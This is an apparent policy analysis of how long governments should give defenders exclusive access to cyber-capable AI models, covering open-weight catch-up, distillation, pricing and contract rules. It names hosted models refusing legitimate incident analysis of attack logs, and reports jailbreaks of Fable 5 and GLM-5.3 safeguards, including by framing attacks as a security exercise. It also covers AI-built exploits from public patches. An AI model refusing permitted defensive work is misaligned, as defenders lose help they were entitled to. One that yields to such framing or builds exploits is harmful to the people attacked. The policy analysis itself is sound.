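Five to seven months is therefore a reasonable estimate for this route, and the assumed 180 days falls within that range. A three-month window would end with some of the head start left, but a nine-month window would very probably outlast it.

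The US government can do little to lengthen the head start. Its testing framework exempts open-weight models, and Mozilla reports that US officials debated banning them over the summer and decided against it. A ban would have put pressure on American developers and users but could not have stopped Z.ai or Moonshot from publishing such models in China.

### Patches and prices

For some flaws, the head start ends well before attackers have a model as good as the defender's, because attackers can use published fixes. Mozilla, for example, publishes fixes to Firefox's code some time before users receive the update. Researchers at Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could use these fixes to attack people still waiting for the update. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, and each attack cost about $1,000 in computing (Ament, Edelman and Barry,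 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*).

An ordinary criminal starting from scratch couldn't have repeated this for $1,000, since the team spent over $100,000 on preparation and experiments. To attack recent versions, the model also needed a separate flaw that Mozilla didn't yet know about and has since fixed. Similar spending on Google Chrome produced no working attack. Even so, the result weakens one of the better arguments for Glasswing, which is that a supplier like Mozilla can repair its software and protect everyone who uses it. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep security repairs private until they are ready to release them. This would protect more of the head start than another few weeks of exclusive access.

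Prices are also falling quickly. In September, Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. If the same rate applied to hacking, the typical cost of solving Zero Energy with GPT-6.2 Astra's level of capability would fall from $168 to about $13 in a year.

Open-weight models are already cheaper to run. AISI calculated that, at the developers' list prices, an attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. An attempt with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, cost $1.19 but didn't get as far. These differences would hardly matter to an intelligence service, but they matter to a criminal who wants to attack ten thousand small companies. The head start therefore lasts longer against mass crime than against a government, though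 falling prices reduce that extra time.

### Rival developers and the cryptography findings

Closed developers catch up with each other much faster. In April, AISI recorded two of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had ever seen, from Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By 23 June, an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber was ahead of Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Mythos 5 was then offline under the export order.

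This did not immediately help attackers, because OpenAI also restricted its cyber model. But one company's restrictions only work if every other company with the same capability restricts access too, and Anthropic had no way to ensure that in April.

Both companies did show restraint over cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves that a website is genuine. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models in recent months. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that neither company will publish its methods, and *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security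 to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that both are restricting access to the research.

The two companies, working separately, got similar results within months, so a third could do the same, although the statement does not make clear whether they found the same weaknesses. The companies themselves note that "American labs are not the only research labs". They say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public.

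Secrecy harms defenders less when the weakness is in cryptography than when it is in ordinary software. Defenders need the model to find bugs in their own code, so withholding it slows repairs, but they can already replace weak cryptography with the post-quantum standards published by the US standards body NIST. These standards are designed to withstand future quantum computers and use different mathematics that does not share the weaknesses, so a bank can switch to them without knowing how the old system fails. Knowing which algorithms are affected would help the bank decide which systems to change first, but the companies did not name them.

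The switch is slow. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to need several more years to finish their own, but they now aim for the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. That gives two of the world's most capable software companies almost seven months, about as long as Barry's gap between open and closed models in cybersecurity. The comparison slightly understates the head start, because Barry compares models that outsiders can test, while Anthropic and OpenAI made these discoveries with unreleased models. Still, a hospital or a local utility is unlikely to move as fast as these companies.

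### Copying a model through its answers

A developer can also catch up by distilling a stronger model. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks in July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), an unnamed US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

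The White House had taken a somewhat different position in a memorandum of 23 April, quoted in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026). It said that unauthorised copies fall short of the original and only appear to match it on select benchmarks. If so, distillation has narrowed the gap in benchmark scores more than the gap in actual capability, and the US official's concern is less urgent. Lebovic thinks the White House's claim was true until a few months before the memorandum but no longer holds consistently, and gives the cyber skills of GLM-5.1, an earlier Z.ai model, as a counterexample.

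Restricting access to a model could delay its imitators as well as its users, because it hinders distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the original's answers. Distillation requires a great many answers. If only a few hundred known organisations can use the model, a rival will find it hard to collect enough answers unnoticed, and the safeguards on the public version block many of the cyber answers it would want most. Governments could therefore set longer exclusivity windows than the measured gap suggests.

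The longer gap in cyber is weak evidence for this because it existed before the restrictions did. AISI measured a cyber gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The general gap averaged about three months in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The methods differ, but something other than Project Glasswing must have been slowing open-weight models' progress in hacking.

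Z.ai's training of GLM-5.3 is also evidence against a large effect. The company had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. There, a computer can often check whether an attempt succeeded, so the developer doesn't need a stronger model to supply the answers. Z.ai may have used outputs from American models at other stages, and restrictions may have slowed it down somewhat. Until someone publishes an estimate of the delay, a government planning a window should assume that the restriction adds little to the head start. Restricting access will also lead some customers to buy from an open-weight rival.

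### Stolen access and weak safeguards

Theft can end a head start immediately. For the Discord group that reportedly got into Mythos in April, the wait was zero days.

A stolen account is still much less dangerous than a published model, because only a few people can use it and the developer can close it. Stolen weights would be about as bad as an open-weight release. Each new partner increases the risk that an account will be stolen. Anthropic's expansion of Glasswing in June covered far more of the world's software, but it also quadrupled the number of organisations whose contractors and passwords Anthropic had to trust.

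Attackers can also use the public version if they get past its safeguards, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. Safeguards on closed models still make a difference. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but none of these techniques worked on Claude models with safeguards in place. Anthropic ran this test, comparing its own models with a competitor's, and a determined attacker would try more than simple techniques. But the Epoch AI team had a similar experience with GLM-5.3 when they presented their Firefox attacks as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards stopped them.

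The gap between closed and open-weight models therefore also limits what safeguards on a closed model can achieve. An attacker who can do the job with GLM-5.3 has no reason to try to get past Fable 5's classifiers. The safeguards protect against tasks that only the newest closed models can do, and the set of those tasks changes with every open-weight release.

### What attackers used in autumn 2026

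Britain's NCSC has given the best public account of which models attackers use. On 24 November it reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) says the attackers combined software made for authorised security testing with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. The agency said the attackers worked faster, more cheaply and more persistently, but exploited no new kinds of weakness and gained no new abilities. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks the NCSC had seen.

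Restrictions on Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Astra could not have stopped these attackers, because they didn't need either model. Attackers who can exploit an old, well-known vulnerability with a cheap model will do so. Saxe had argued similarly in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, reasoning that criminals can run an open-weight model privately at every stage of an attack. The rise began soon after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, but the NCSC did not name a model, and the timing alone doesn't establish a connection.

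In June, progress in open-weight models had not yet made the debate about Mythos moot, although Uren (2026) wrote that it had. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for hacking at the time, was significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. Organisations with access to those closed models still had months to make repairs.

By early November, it had not become common for criminals to exploit large numbers of unknown flaws found by AI before anyone could respond, which is the kind of attack Glasswing was supposed to prevent. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that suppliers were patching at an extraordinary rate, with more than a thousand fixes to the Linux kernel in one month, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne,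 still warned of an unprecedented number of incidents in the months ahead.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, took the lack of disaster as evidence that the original fears were exaggerated. In early autumn he argued that even if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos's weights in April, the world would have been more or less fine, with more incidents but no sudden break. By 30 October the PHP flaws and other serious disclosures had made him less comfortable. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but doubts that "fine" was the right word for a forced and expensive change in how the industry handles software.

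His evidence comes from GLM-5.3, which arrived in August, when conditions were different from those in April. Glasswing partners had by then been repairing their own code for more than four months, so the head start itself may be one reason GLM-5.3 did so little visible damage. That explanation works for companies like Cloudflare and Mozilla, but much less well for the volunteer-run projects, whose maintainers had patched only a small share of the flaws Anthropic reported to them.

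## Paying for exclusive access and releasing older versions later

Developers have so far covered most of the cost of exclusive access. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits for Glasswing, and OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 from most of its customers for 13 days without compensation. A company that loses sales during an exclusive period has a reason to end it early, even when a longer one would protect more computers. The government could pay for the delay if the public benefits from it.

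### Francis's proposal

Francis (2026) argued for state funding in the magazine Palladium in August. He runs Abel Police, which sells AI to police forces, and his main concern is military power rather than software repair. He starts from the release of Kimi K3. Research and training can take more than half of a leading developer's computing budget. A company that serves someone else's open-weight model pays none of that, so it can charge less than OpenAI and Anthropic. If enough customers switch, American developers lose the income that pays for new models, and the US military loses models it increasingly relies on.

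Francis adds that foreign companies may be able to distill any model the public can use, so he doubts that Anthropic should sell its next model at all. He proposes that the government guarantee or directly finance training runs. The government and its partners would keep the full capabilities, while the public would get "heavily neutered" models that still earned some money. As AI systems take over more of the research that improves them, he expects commercial models to mostly stagnate and the government to finance all further training and use the resulting models.

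Francis says his plan is nearly current policy, since Mythos already goes to selected users and Fable to everyone else, and that the only real change would be the state sharing the cost. This understates the change, because Fable is limited mainly in cybersecurity and biology, whereas under his plan the public would have less capable models for everything. He also doesn't specify a price, how partners would be chosen, or when the public would get anything better.

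He concedes that the plan may be unnecessary if customers keep paying for American models. They were paying in May, when Anthropic said its annualized revenue had passed $47 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*. But that was before Kimi K3 came out.

Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) starts from the same weak economics but makes a more drastic proposal. It would let the companies fail and then turn them into national laboratories under democratic control, whereas Francis would spend public money to keep them in private hands.

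### Ferren's subsidy for defenders

Ferren also wants the government to spend money, but on giving more people access. He expects companies about to go public to find it harder to justify free or cheap access for defenders, because they will owe shareholders a profit. Where that happens, he wants targeted public funding to pay for the access. He also wants the government to coordinate the developers' programmes and arrange testing of neglected open-source projects and industrial control systems.

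His plan is close to what *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) calls "differential access", shaping access to AI so that it favours defenders. The paper argues that developers had concentrated on blocking misuse and done too little to get defenders to use the tools. The state's payments rise with the number of defenders who get access under Ferren's plan, and with the number of customers shut out under Francis's.

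### Adding a timetable

No detailed public proposal seems to combine state payment with a timed release of older versions. The closest is an online forum post, *Proposal: The Glasswing Standard*, which includes a timetable but no state payment. Developers and the government would agree on a standard group of organisations that get each new model two to three months early. Each organisation would regularly publish its view of whether the model was safe to release. At first the developer would still decide when to release it, but later a release might need the approval of a large majority of the group.

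*Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes requiring developers to release a much smaller version of each frontier model after a set delay, so that outsiders can do safety research on it. The proposal is a precedent for writing a delay into a legal duty to release, although the smaller model wouldn't give defenders the frontier model's capability.

Under a combined scheme, the government could pay a developer for a period of exclusive access to each new model. During that period, agencies and trusted partners would use the full model and everyone else would use the previous one. When the period ends, the developer would release the model to the public and the next model would become exclusive. The public would stay roughly one period behind, whereas Francis would let the gap keep growing.

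Even a constant delay can leave the public with much weaker models than the partners have. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* cites a British government assessment that AI cyber capabilities are doubling every four months. At that rate, the public's models would have half the cyber capability of the partners' models with a four-month delay, and an eighth with a one-year delay.

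The contract would also have to define "release." A critic of the forum post pointed out that the public got Fable instead of Mythos. Fable's limits on cyber work look permanent. A scheme that promises to release older versions later should therefore also set a date or condition for releasing the restricted abilities. Otherwise, the public may get every older model without its full cyber abilities.

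### The price of a three-month delay

Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official who was working for OpenAI by August, made the developers' financial case against delay in June. He argued that developers recover a significant part of a model's enormous training cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink (quoted in Simon Willison's Weblog, 2026). By his reasoning, each week of delay leaves developers less time to recover that cost.

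Invented figures make the argument easier to test. Suppose a new model brings in $1 billion in its first month on the market, and that this falls by 20% each month as competitors improve. Revenue over a year is

**1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8¹¹ = (1 − 0.8¹²) / 0.2 = $4.66 billion**

If the government keeps the finished model off the market for three months while competitors keep improving, the developer misses its three best months, worth 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 = $2.44 billion, or 52% of the year's revenue. It earns $0.51 billion in month four, its first month of sales.

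| Delay | Lost revenue | Share of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $1.00 billion | 21% |
| 2 months | $1.80 billion | 39% |
| 3 months | $2.44 billion | 52% |
| 6 months | $3.69 billion | 79% |

The result depends on how fast the model loses value. If revenue fell by 10% a month, a three-month delay would cost 38% of the year's total, and at 30% a month it would cost 67%. The result depends even more on the assumption that competitors keep improving their models during the delay. If none of them did, the model would still earn $1 billion in its first month of sale, and the developer would lose only the three lowest-earning months at the end of the year, worth $0.33 billion, or 7% of the total.

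Lost revenue also overstates the developer's lost profit, because serving fewer customers takes less computing power. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimated that OpenAI took in about $6 billion and spent about $4 billion on running its models during the four months in 2025 when GPT-5 was its main model. That is a gross margin of around 30%. At that margin, losing $2.44 billion in sales would reduce gross profit by $0.73 billion. If the developer has already paid for the computers and has no other use for them, its loss would be closer to the full $2.44 billion. A fair price for the hypothetical three-month window would be somewhere between these two amounts.

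The GPT-5 figures support Ball's claim that the selling period is short. Sevilla and colleagues note that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5's base model within three months. But the same figures make it doubtful that a model earns back its development cost in that period, even without a delay. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch and made a gross profit of about $2 billion in the four months after it. Salaries, marketing and other operating costs used up roughly all of that profit. Investors covered the remaining costs because they expected later models to earn much more.

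The $6 billion also came from everything OpenAI sold, including older models. Most subscribers don't cancel when the next model is a few weeks late, so a delay costs the company only the extra income the new model would have brought. The example counts all of the model's income as extra, so its 52% is probably too high for an established company.

After the June suspension of Fable 5, FutureSearch left its central estimate of Anthropic's annual revenue for May 2027 unchanged at $93 billion, but cut the chance that Anthropic would go public by then from about 88% to 78%. It expected most, but not all, of that drop to reverse if the order ended, because investors now knew that the government could suspend a company's main product. Ball's argument may therefore apply more to the cost of raising money than to lost sales.

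### Costs outside the sum

Some customers who switch during the delay won't come back. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that foreign customers might leave and that sudden orders have a "chilling effect" on research, since a company may hesitate to launch a model it could be forced to withdraw. Ball also wrote that investors are building data centres for a worldwide market, and that nobody spends $100 billion to serve the hundred companies that the government approves. That market would survive an occasional three-month exclusive period but not permanent exclusivity.

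The example also leaves out the people who would have used the model, most of whom have nothing to do with cybersecurity. Paying the developer doesn't help them or the defenders outside the partner group.

Two benefits could offset part of the cost of exclusive access. If restricted access slows distillation at all, the model may hold its value a little longer. The government would also get to use the model, which has some value apart from delaying wider release.

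Francis's final stage, in which the state pays for all training, would cost far more than a few exclusive access periods. Sevilla and colleagues put OpenAI's 2025 research and development spending at $15 billion. A government that took over this spending would start at about that much a year for one company, and would also have to decide whether to compensate the company for lost commercial income.

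Ferren's subsidy looks cheap by comparison. The gross profit lost in the hypothetical example is seven times Glasswing's $100 million in credits. Some of the money could go to the volunteers who repair open-source software.

How the government pays matters as well as how much. If it reimburses costs, the developer has little reason to keep them down and some reason to charge general research to the contract. If it guarantees to top up disappointing sales, the developer has less reason to sell. A fixed fee agreed before training avoids both problems, but neither side knows yet how capable the model will be, so the government may pay for exclusive use of a mediocre one. It could agree on the fee in advance and pay only if the model passes the classified cyber benchmark, but developers would then train for the benchmark, and rewarding that is worrying.

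### How long should the state pay?

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses a Stackelberg game, in which one party commits first and others respond, to work out how long defenders should have a model to themselves. The developer first chooses the length of this exclusive period. Attackers and defenders then race to exploit or patch the same flaws, each with the model available to them. The defender has more steps to complete, so giving both sides a better model at the same time leads to more attacks and hardly helps the defender. A head start does help the defender, and the developer weighs that benefit against a cost for every week of delay.

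For Mythos Preview, the best exclusive access window was 168 days with two flaws and 84 days with one. These are rough estimates, because Landolt and colleagues had to choose a value for the cost of delay, on which there is no public data, and used a panel of AI-simulated experts to estimate how well each model performs each step. The direction of the result is more useful than the number of days: developers choose shorter windows when delay costs them more. Landolt and colleagues note that the chosen window can be shorter than is best for society, which is the best economic argument for paying for exclusive access.

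It also shows that if the state covered the whole cost of delay, the developer would have no reason ever to release the model. In the game, a longer window never hurts the defender, because the only defender has the model and the attacker can't get an equal one elsewhere. In reality, other defenders are waiting for access and attackers have other sources, so a contract that pays by the month needs a rule for when it ends.

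Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, includes the attackers' other sources. A window works for a given defender only if that defender installs protection before attackers obtain a substitute and before the public release. If both waiting times are random, with constant rates, the chance of this is

**μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))**

where μ is the rate at which defenders install protection, λ the rate at which attackers obtain a substitute and τ the length of the window. Suppose defenders take 90 days on average and attackers 180. A 90-day window then succeeds 52% of the time and a 180-day window 63%. Even a window that never closed would succeed only 67% of the time. With slow defenders and fast attackers the result is much worse. If the averages are two years for defenders and three months for attackers, a one-year window succeeds about 11% of the time.

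The formula leaves out the losses of everyone waiting for access, so it can't determine by itself how long the window should be. But it shows why paying for faster repairs is usually better than paying for a longer window.

### Rules for ending exclusivity

A fixed date is the simplest rule. Everyone can plan around it, and no official has to certify anything. It would address one of Ball's complaints in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), that nobody, including the administration, knows what a developer must do to get approval under the present system. But partners may finish their repairs long before the date, or have hardly started when it arrives. Both sides can also exploit the rule. A developer that is paid for each exclusive period can split one advance into two versions to get a second period, and officials who want more time can ask for an extension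 in the last week, when the developer is least able to argue.

The government could instead end the window when partners have patched an agreed share of the flaws they found. Commey favours tying early access to milestones of this kind, such as tested patches and open-source projects covered, because they measure protection rather than time. But partners could prolong their exclusive access by patching slowly, and a developer paid a monthly fee would also gain from the delay. Partners could also reach the target early by reporting many easy flaws and leaving out the hard ones. The target may also take too long to reach. At the pace of Glasswing's open-source repairs, patching 80% of the reported flaws would take around three more years, even if Anthropic reported no new ones.

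Parity with open-weight models is the most logical condition for release, since exclusivity does little good once anyone can download the same capability. But the measured gap varies by months depending on the test, so whoever chooses the test largely determines the release date. An official who wanted to keep the model exclusive could point to a hard cyber range that no open-weight model had finished. A foreign company that wanted American models released, or wanted the prestige, could tune its own model to a public test. Attackers may also have had the open-weight model for weeks by the time testers confirm parity.

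If release depended on tested safeguards, the developer could release the model once its public version reliably refused dangerous requests. This is close to what Anthropic did with Fable 5. The developer controls the result, so its incentives depend on whether sales or the state's fee would earn it more. If sales would earn more, it will train the safeguards to pass the known tests, but otherwise it can take its time. A developer can also pass by making the model refuse almost everything that mentions security, and Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 in June did block more harmless coding requests. The test would therefore have to count how often defenders are wrongly refused as well as how often attackers succeed, and neither the developer nor the buyer could pay the testers by the month.

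Under the forum post's rule, the early users themselves approve the release, even though they benefit from waiting. The post's author hopes that public reports would show over time which organisations judge well. Such reports might discourage the most obvious stalling.

A combination of rules would be harder to abuse than any single one. The contract could set a deadline after which the payments stop and the model goes on sale with safeguards. It could also allow an earlier release if the safeguards pass independent tests or a comparable open-weight model appears. Slow patching would not extend the exclusive period. With a head start of perhaps five to seven months in cyber capability, a deadline of about three months would leave some margin for error. Commey also lists events that should reopen a release decision at any time: new foreign weights, a large fall in the cost of running models,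 evidence that users are removing safeguards, and partners' failure to deliver promised repairs. Failure to deliver repairs should count in favour of wider access, since partners who aren't repairing anything don't need exclusivity.

### GPT-2 and the difference between access and weights

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 is the usual example of a staged release. The company announced the language model in February, published the smallest of four versions and released the larger ones over the year. Commey counts 264 days between the announcement and the release of the largest version's weights. OpenAI had set no date in advance, and at each stage it looked for signs of misuse and decided whether to continue. In August, about ten weeks before the last stage, two researchers published their own model of the same size. From then on, OpenAI's delay no longer protected anyone from a model of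 that kind, which is the problem a parity rule is meant to solve.

GPT-2's staged release differs from this scheme because no government was paying, and OpenAI was releasing larger versions of one model rather than older models as new ones replaced them. OpenAI also published the weights, so it couldn't withdraw any stage, whereas a company that hosts its model can. The test for ending exclusivity can therefore be fairly mild if the next stage is hosted access, but should be much stricter if the next stage is downloadable weights.

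Hosted access also has a drawback for defenders, because the developer's safeguards can block their work. According to Commey, when Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, its team wanted AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Commercial hosted models refused because the records were full of real attack commands. The team did the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the evidence inside the company. Commey suggests two remedies that don't require publishing weights. Critical organisations could keep a vetted model on their own premises, or developers could give identified incident teams an emergency mode with strict logging.

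To publish an old model's weights, a developer would want the state to pay more than the model's remaining revenue, because a free model would also compete with the developer's newer products. In the invented example, all the revenue after the first year totals only $0.34 billion. The security risk depends on what attackers can already download. If a comparable open-weight model exists, releasing another adds little risk. If none does, small-time criminals get nearly the whole benefit at once, though a state agency may already have found another way to get similar capabilities. Not every defender can run a downloaded model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI accelerators, the specialised chips that run such models, for Kimi K3, and few hospitals have those.

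### Satellite pictures and secret patents

The US government has bought exclusivity before. In October 2001, as the war in Afghanistan began, the National Imagery and Mapping Agency bought exclusive rights to pictures of the country taken by Ikonos, a commercial satellite owned by Space Imaging. It paid roughly $1.9 million a month and let the deal lapse after about two months. The government also had the legal power to restrict what the satellite photographed, but buying the pictures achieved much the same result without using it.

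The deal was cheap because it covered only one area, and Space Imaging could go on selling pictures of everywhere else. A model can't be divided by region, but a developer can separate its abilities to some extent, as Anthropic does with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. A government could pay for a period of exclusive access to only the advanced cyber functions. It would owe the developer for lost sales to security customers, a small part of the $2.44 billion, and most of the public would lose nothing. Exclusive rights to the pictures were also worth having only while no one else could take similar ones, and a competing American satellite, QuickBird, reached orbit that same month.

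Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if publishing the patent application would harm national security. In peacetime an order lasts at most a year, but the government can renew it each year. The inventor may then claim compensation for the damage the order causes and for the government's own use of the invention. If they can't agree on an amount, the government may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest.

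Inventors have found it hard to prove their losses in court, because nobody knows what an unsold product would have earned. An AI developer with millions of customers could estimate its losses better, but it would still have to show how fast competitors would have caught up, which determines whether a three-month delay costs 7% or 52%. A yearly review is far too slow for a product that loses most of its value within a year. The act covers patent applications, not models on a server, so Congress would need to write a new law. The act does show that an order can include a right to payment, which Lutnick's letter to Anthropic in June did not.

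### Dependence on one buyer

A developer that mostly serves the government has to accept the government's terms. It may lose the staff and habits it needs to sell to anyone else, and then one budget dispute could stop a training run. Officials could also use the contract to punish a company they disliked. That risk is realistic, since the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic before the June order.

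The government would also depend on the developers. If only two or three companies can train such models, it can't easily drop one of them, and the companies will know this when they negotiate. Officials have considered part of this problem. Commey notes that under the June memorandum on AI in national security, agencies must make sure no vendor can disable or substantially change a system they rely on. Short contracts with several developers, with a guaranteed right to sell each model after the exclusive period, would limit the dependence on both sides. Francis's version doesn't include that right, and in its last stage the developers have no customers other than the government.

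### A stagnant public market

Francis considers stagnation of public models an acceptable result, but it would undo much of his plan. He wants to rescue American developers from competitors who give models away, yet his plan would make the American product worse. Customers would have more reason to switch to open-weight models, commercial revenue would fall, and the state would have to pay more to compensate. Chinese companies would supply the models that ordinary American businesses use, including for security work.

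He could answer that Chinese companies would no longer be able to distill the best American models, so their own models would stagnate too. That would help his plan if distillation were the main source of their progress. But Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks with automatic checks, which suggests that they can make good progress without distillation, at least in hacking. A timed release reduces the problem but can't remove it. Customers would know that a better model was coming within months, but OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra eight weeks later, so a three-month delay is longer than the time between two of one company's main models.

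### A buyer that also attacks

The US government defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones, often through flaws in software that both use. Francis writes openly about the offensive use. He reports that the AI budget of US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in computer networks, grew by 2,660% in one year, and he suggests that future models could disrupt other countries' ability to train their own. An agency that attacks foreign networks benefits when flaws stay unrepaired. It also benefits from a longer exclusive access period, because a public release would help others find the flaws it uses.

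A commenter on the forum post argued that governments and contractors that routinely break into systems would pass the checks for early access, while many of their targets would not. The post's author replied that developers can monitor a few dozen organisations much more easily than the whole public. That is true of companies using a hosted service, but an intelligence agency would be unlikely to let a developer read its requests. If the agency ran the model on its own classified computers, the developer would see nothing.

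American agencies already have an internal process for deciding whether to report a software flaw or keep it for their own use, but outsiders rarely learn the results. If taxpayers pay for exclusive access on the grounds that it helps defence, the contract should require the government to report every flaw it finds with the model to the software's maintainers by a set deadline. It could allow a few exceptions, approved by someone outside the agency that wants them. Without this requirement, the government could easily end up paying for more time to carry out attacks.

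### Competitors outside the contract

A contract binds only the companies that sign it. If the government had paid Anthropic alone to withhold Mythos in April, OpenAI could have sold a similarly capable model to the public within weeks, and the government would have been paying for exclusivity it didn't have. Anthropic would also have lost more sales as competitors moved ahead.

Paying every developer with a comparable model to wait would solve part of this problem, and the cost per company might fall. When all of them wait, none gains on the others, so each loses closer to the 7% in the example than to the 52%. But the government would have to pay each new developer that catches up, and a company with a mediocre product might find it more profitable to train a dangerous model and be paid to withhold it than to compete for customers. The larger problem is that the saving depends on everyone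 waiting. The government can make an offer to Google or Meta, but Moonshot already gives its best model away and would have little interest in a contract with the US government, because its strategy is to win the customers that American developers have to turn down.

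## Effects on competition

When a government limits one developer's model, rivals can sell to customers who lose access. For almost three weeks in June 2026, the public could not use Claude Fable 5, while OpenAI kept GPT-5.5 on sale. The government's order could also have sent customers to Chinese companies that give their models away. Companies on an approved partner list may gain an advantage over competitors that have to wait for access.

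### Anthropic's sales during and after the suspension

Ramp, which issues corporate payment cards, tracks which AI developers its business customers pay. Its data cover more than 70,000 American companies, though technology firms are over-represented and many of the largest companies are missing. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*, a Ukrainian report on the data, says 41% of these businesses paid Anthropic in May and 39% paid OpenAI. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis* puts Anthropic's share at 43.5% in July, up 1.1 points from June, and *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* puts it at 43.8% in August. The June figure was therefore 42.4%, so Anthropic's share rose from May to June, the month its best model became unavailable.

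This measure would miss some of the damage, because a business counts as a customer if it pays Anthropic anything, and Opus 4.8 stayed available. Revenue is a more sensitive measure. According to the Financial Times' *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users*, Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the order, and has since rebounded. Willison (2026), summarising the same article, gives annualised revenue of $65 billion for July, up from $47 billion in May. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose 35% in less than two months to over $40 billion, but the newspaper's sources attributed the increase to the launch of GPT-5.6, which came after Fable 5's return. Any gains competitors made from the suspension don't seem to have lasted.

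The data retention required as a condition of Fable 5's return may have mattered more. Anthropic told Fable users that it must keep their data for 30 days, and Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian says the government's retention rules have held back adoption. In July the model accounted for 8.0% of Ramp customers' spending on Anthropic, compared with 28.0% for Opus 4.8. Kharazian thinks actual use of Fable is probably lower than Ramp's estimates, because their sample leans further towards technology firms. But Fable 5 is much more expensive than GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5 soon overtook it, so price might explain most of the weak demand.

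### Did officials single out Anthropic?

Some of Anthropic's supporters say officials treated it worse than its competitors. They argue that Anthropic had warned officials about Mythos and given Fable 5 safeguards so strict that customers complained, then lost both models over a weakness that competitors' models shared. Officials' treatment of GPT-5.6 two weeks later is a good test of this claim.

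| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When officials stepped in | Three days after release | Before release |
| Form | Order with criminal penalties | Request |
| Notice | 90 minutes at most | Talks over at least two weeks |
| Access during the limits | None for two weeks, then Mythos 5 for 100-odd organisations | About 20 customers |
| Time until public access | 19 days (Fable 5) | 13 days |

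OpenAI also faced limits, on GPT-5.6, which disproves the strongest version of the claim, that only Anthropic did. For eight days after Anthropic's Fable 5 came back, OpenAI was the company whose newest model was not yet available to the public.

Officials were still much harsher with Anthropic than with OpenAI. Timing explains part of this, because OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5.6 and could wait, whereas Fable 5 already had users and a reported jailbreak. But timing doesn't explain the 90-minute deadline, or why the order covered Anthropic's own foreign researchers. GPT-5.5 may be the fairer comparison. It was on sale in June and found the same flaws as Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests, yet officials took no action against it.

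The evidence supports unequal treatment but doesn't establish that hostility was the reason. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, which makes retaliation plausible. But the jailbreak report came from Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic that stood to lose from a suspension (although Amazon also develops competing models). Customers may not care about the motive, since a developer on bad terms with officials is a riskier supplier either way.

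### Private talks and unpublished rules

If every developer goes through the same review, they all wait, so their competitive positions change less. The review is still harder on small companies. OpenAI could afford to keep experts in Washington during the GPT-5.6 preview, but a start-up might have to send the people who built the model.

Small companies also know less about the rules. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported on 4 August that even Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details, so any draft they had commented on must have left out a good deal. But the four companies got to read the final text that day, while officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the talks, according to Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*.

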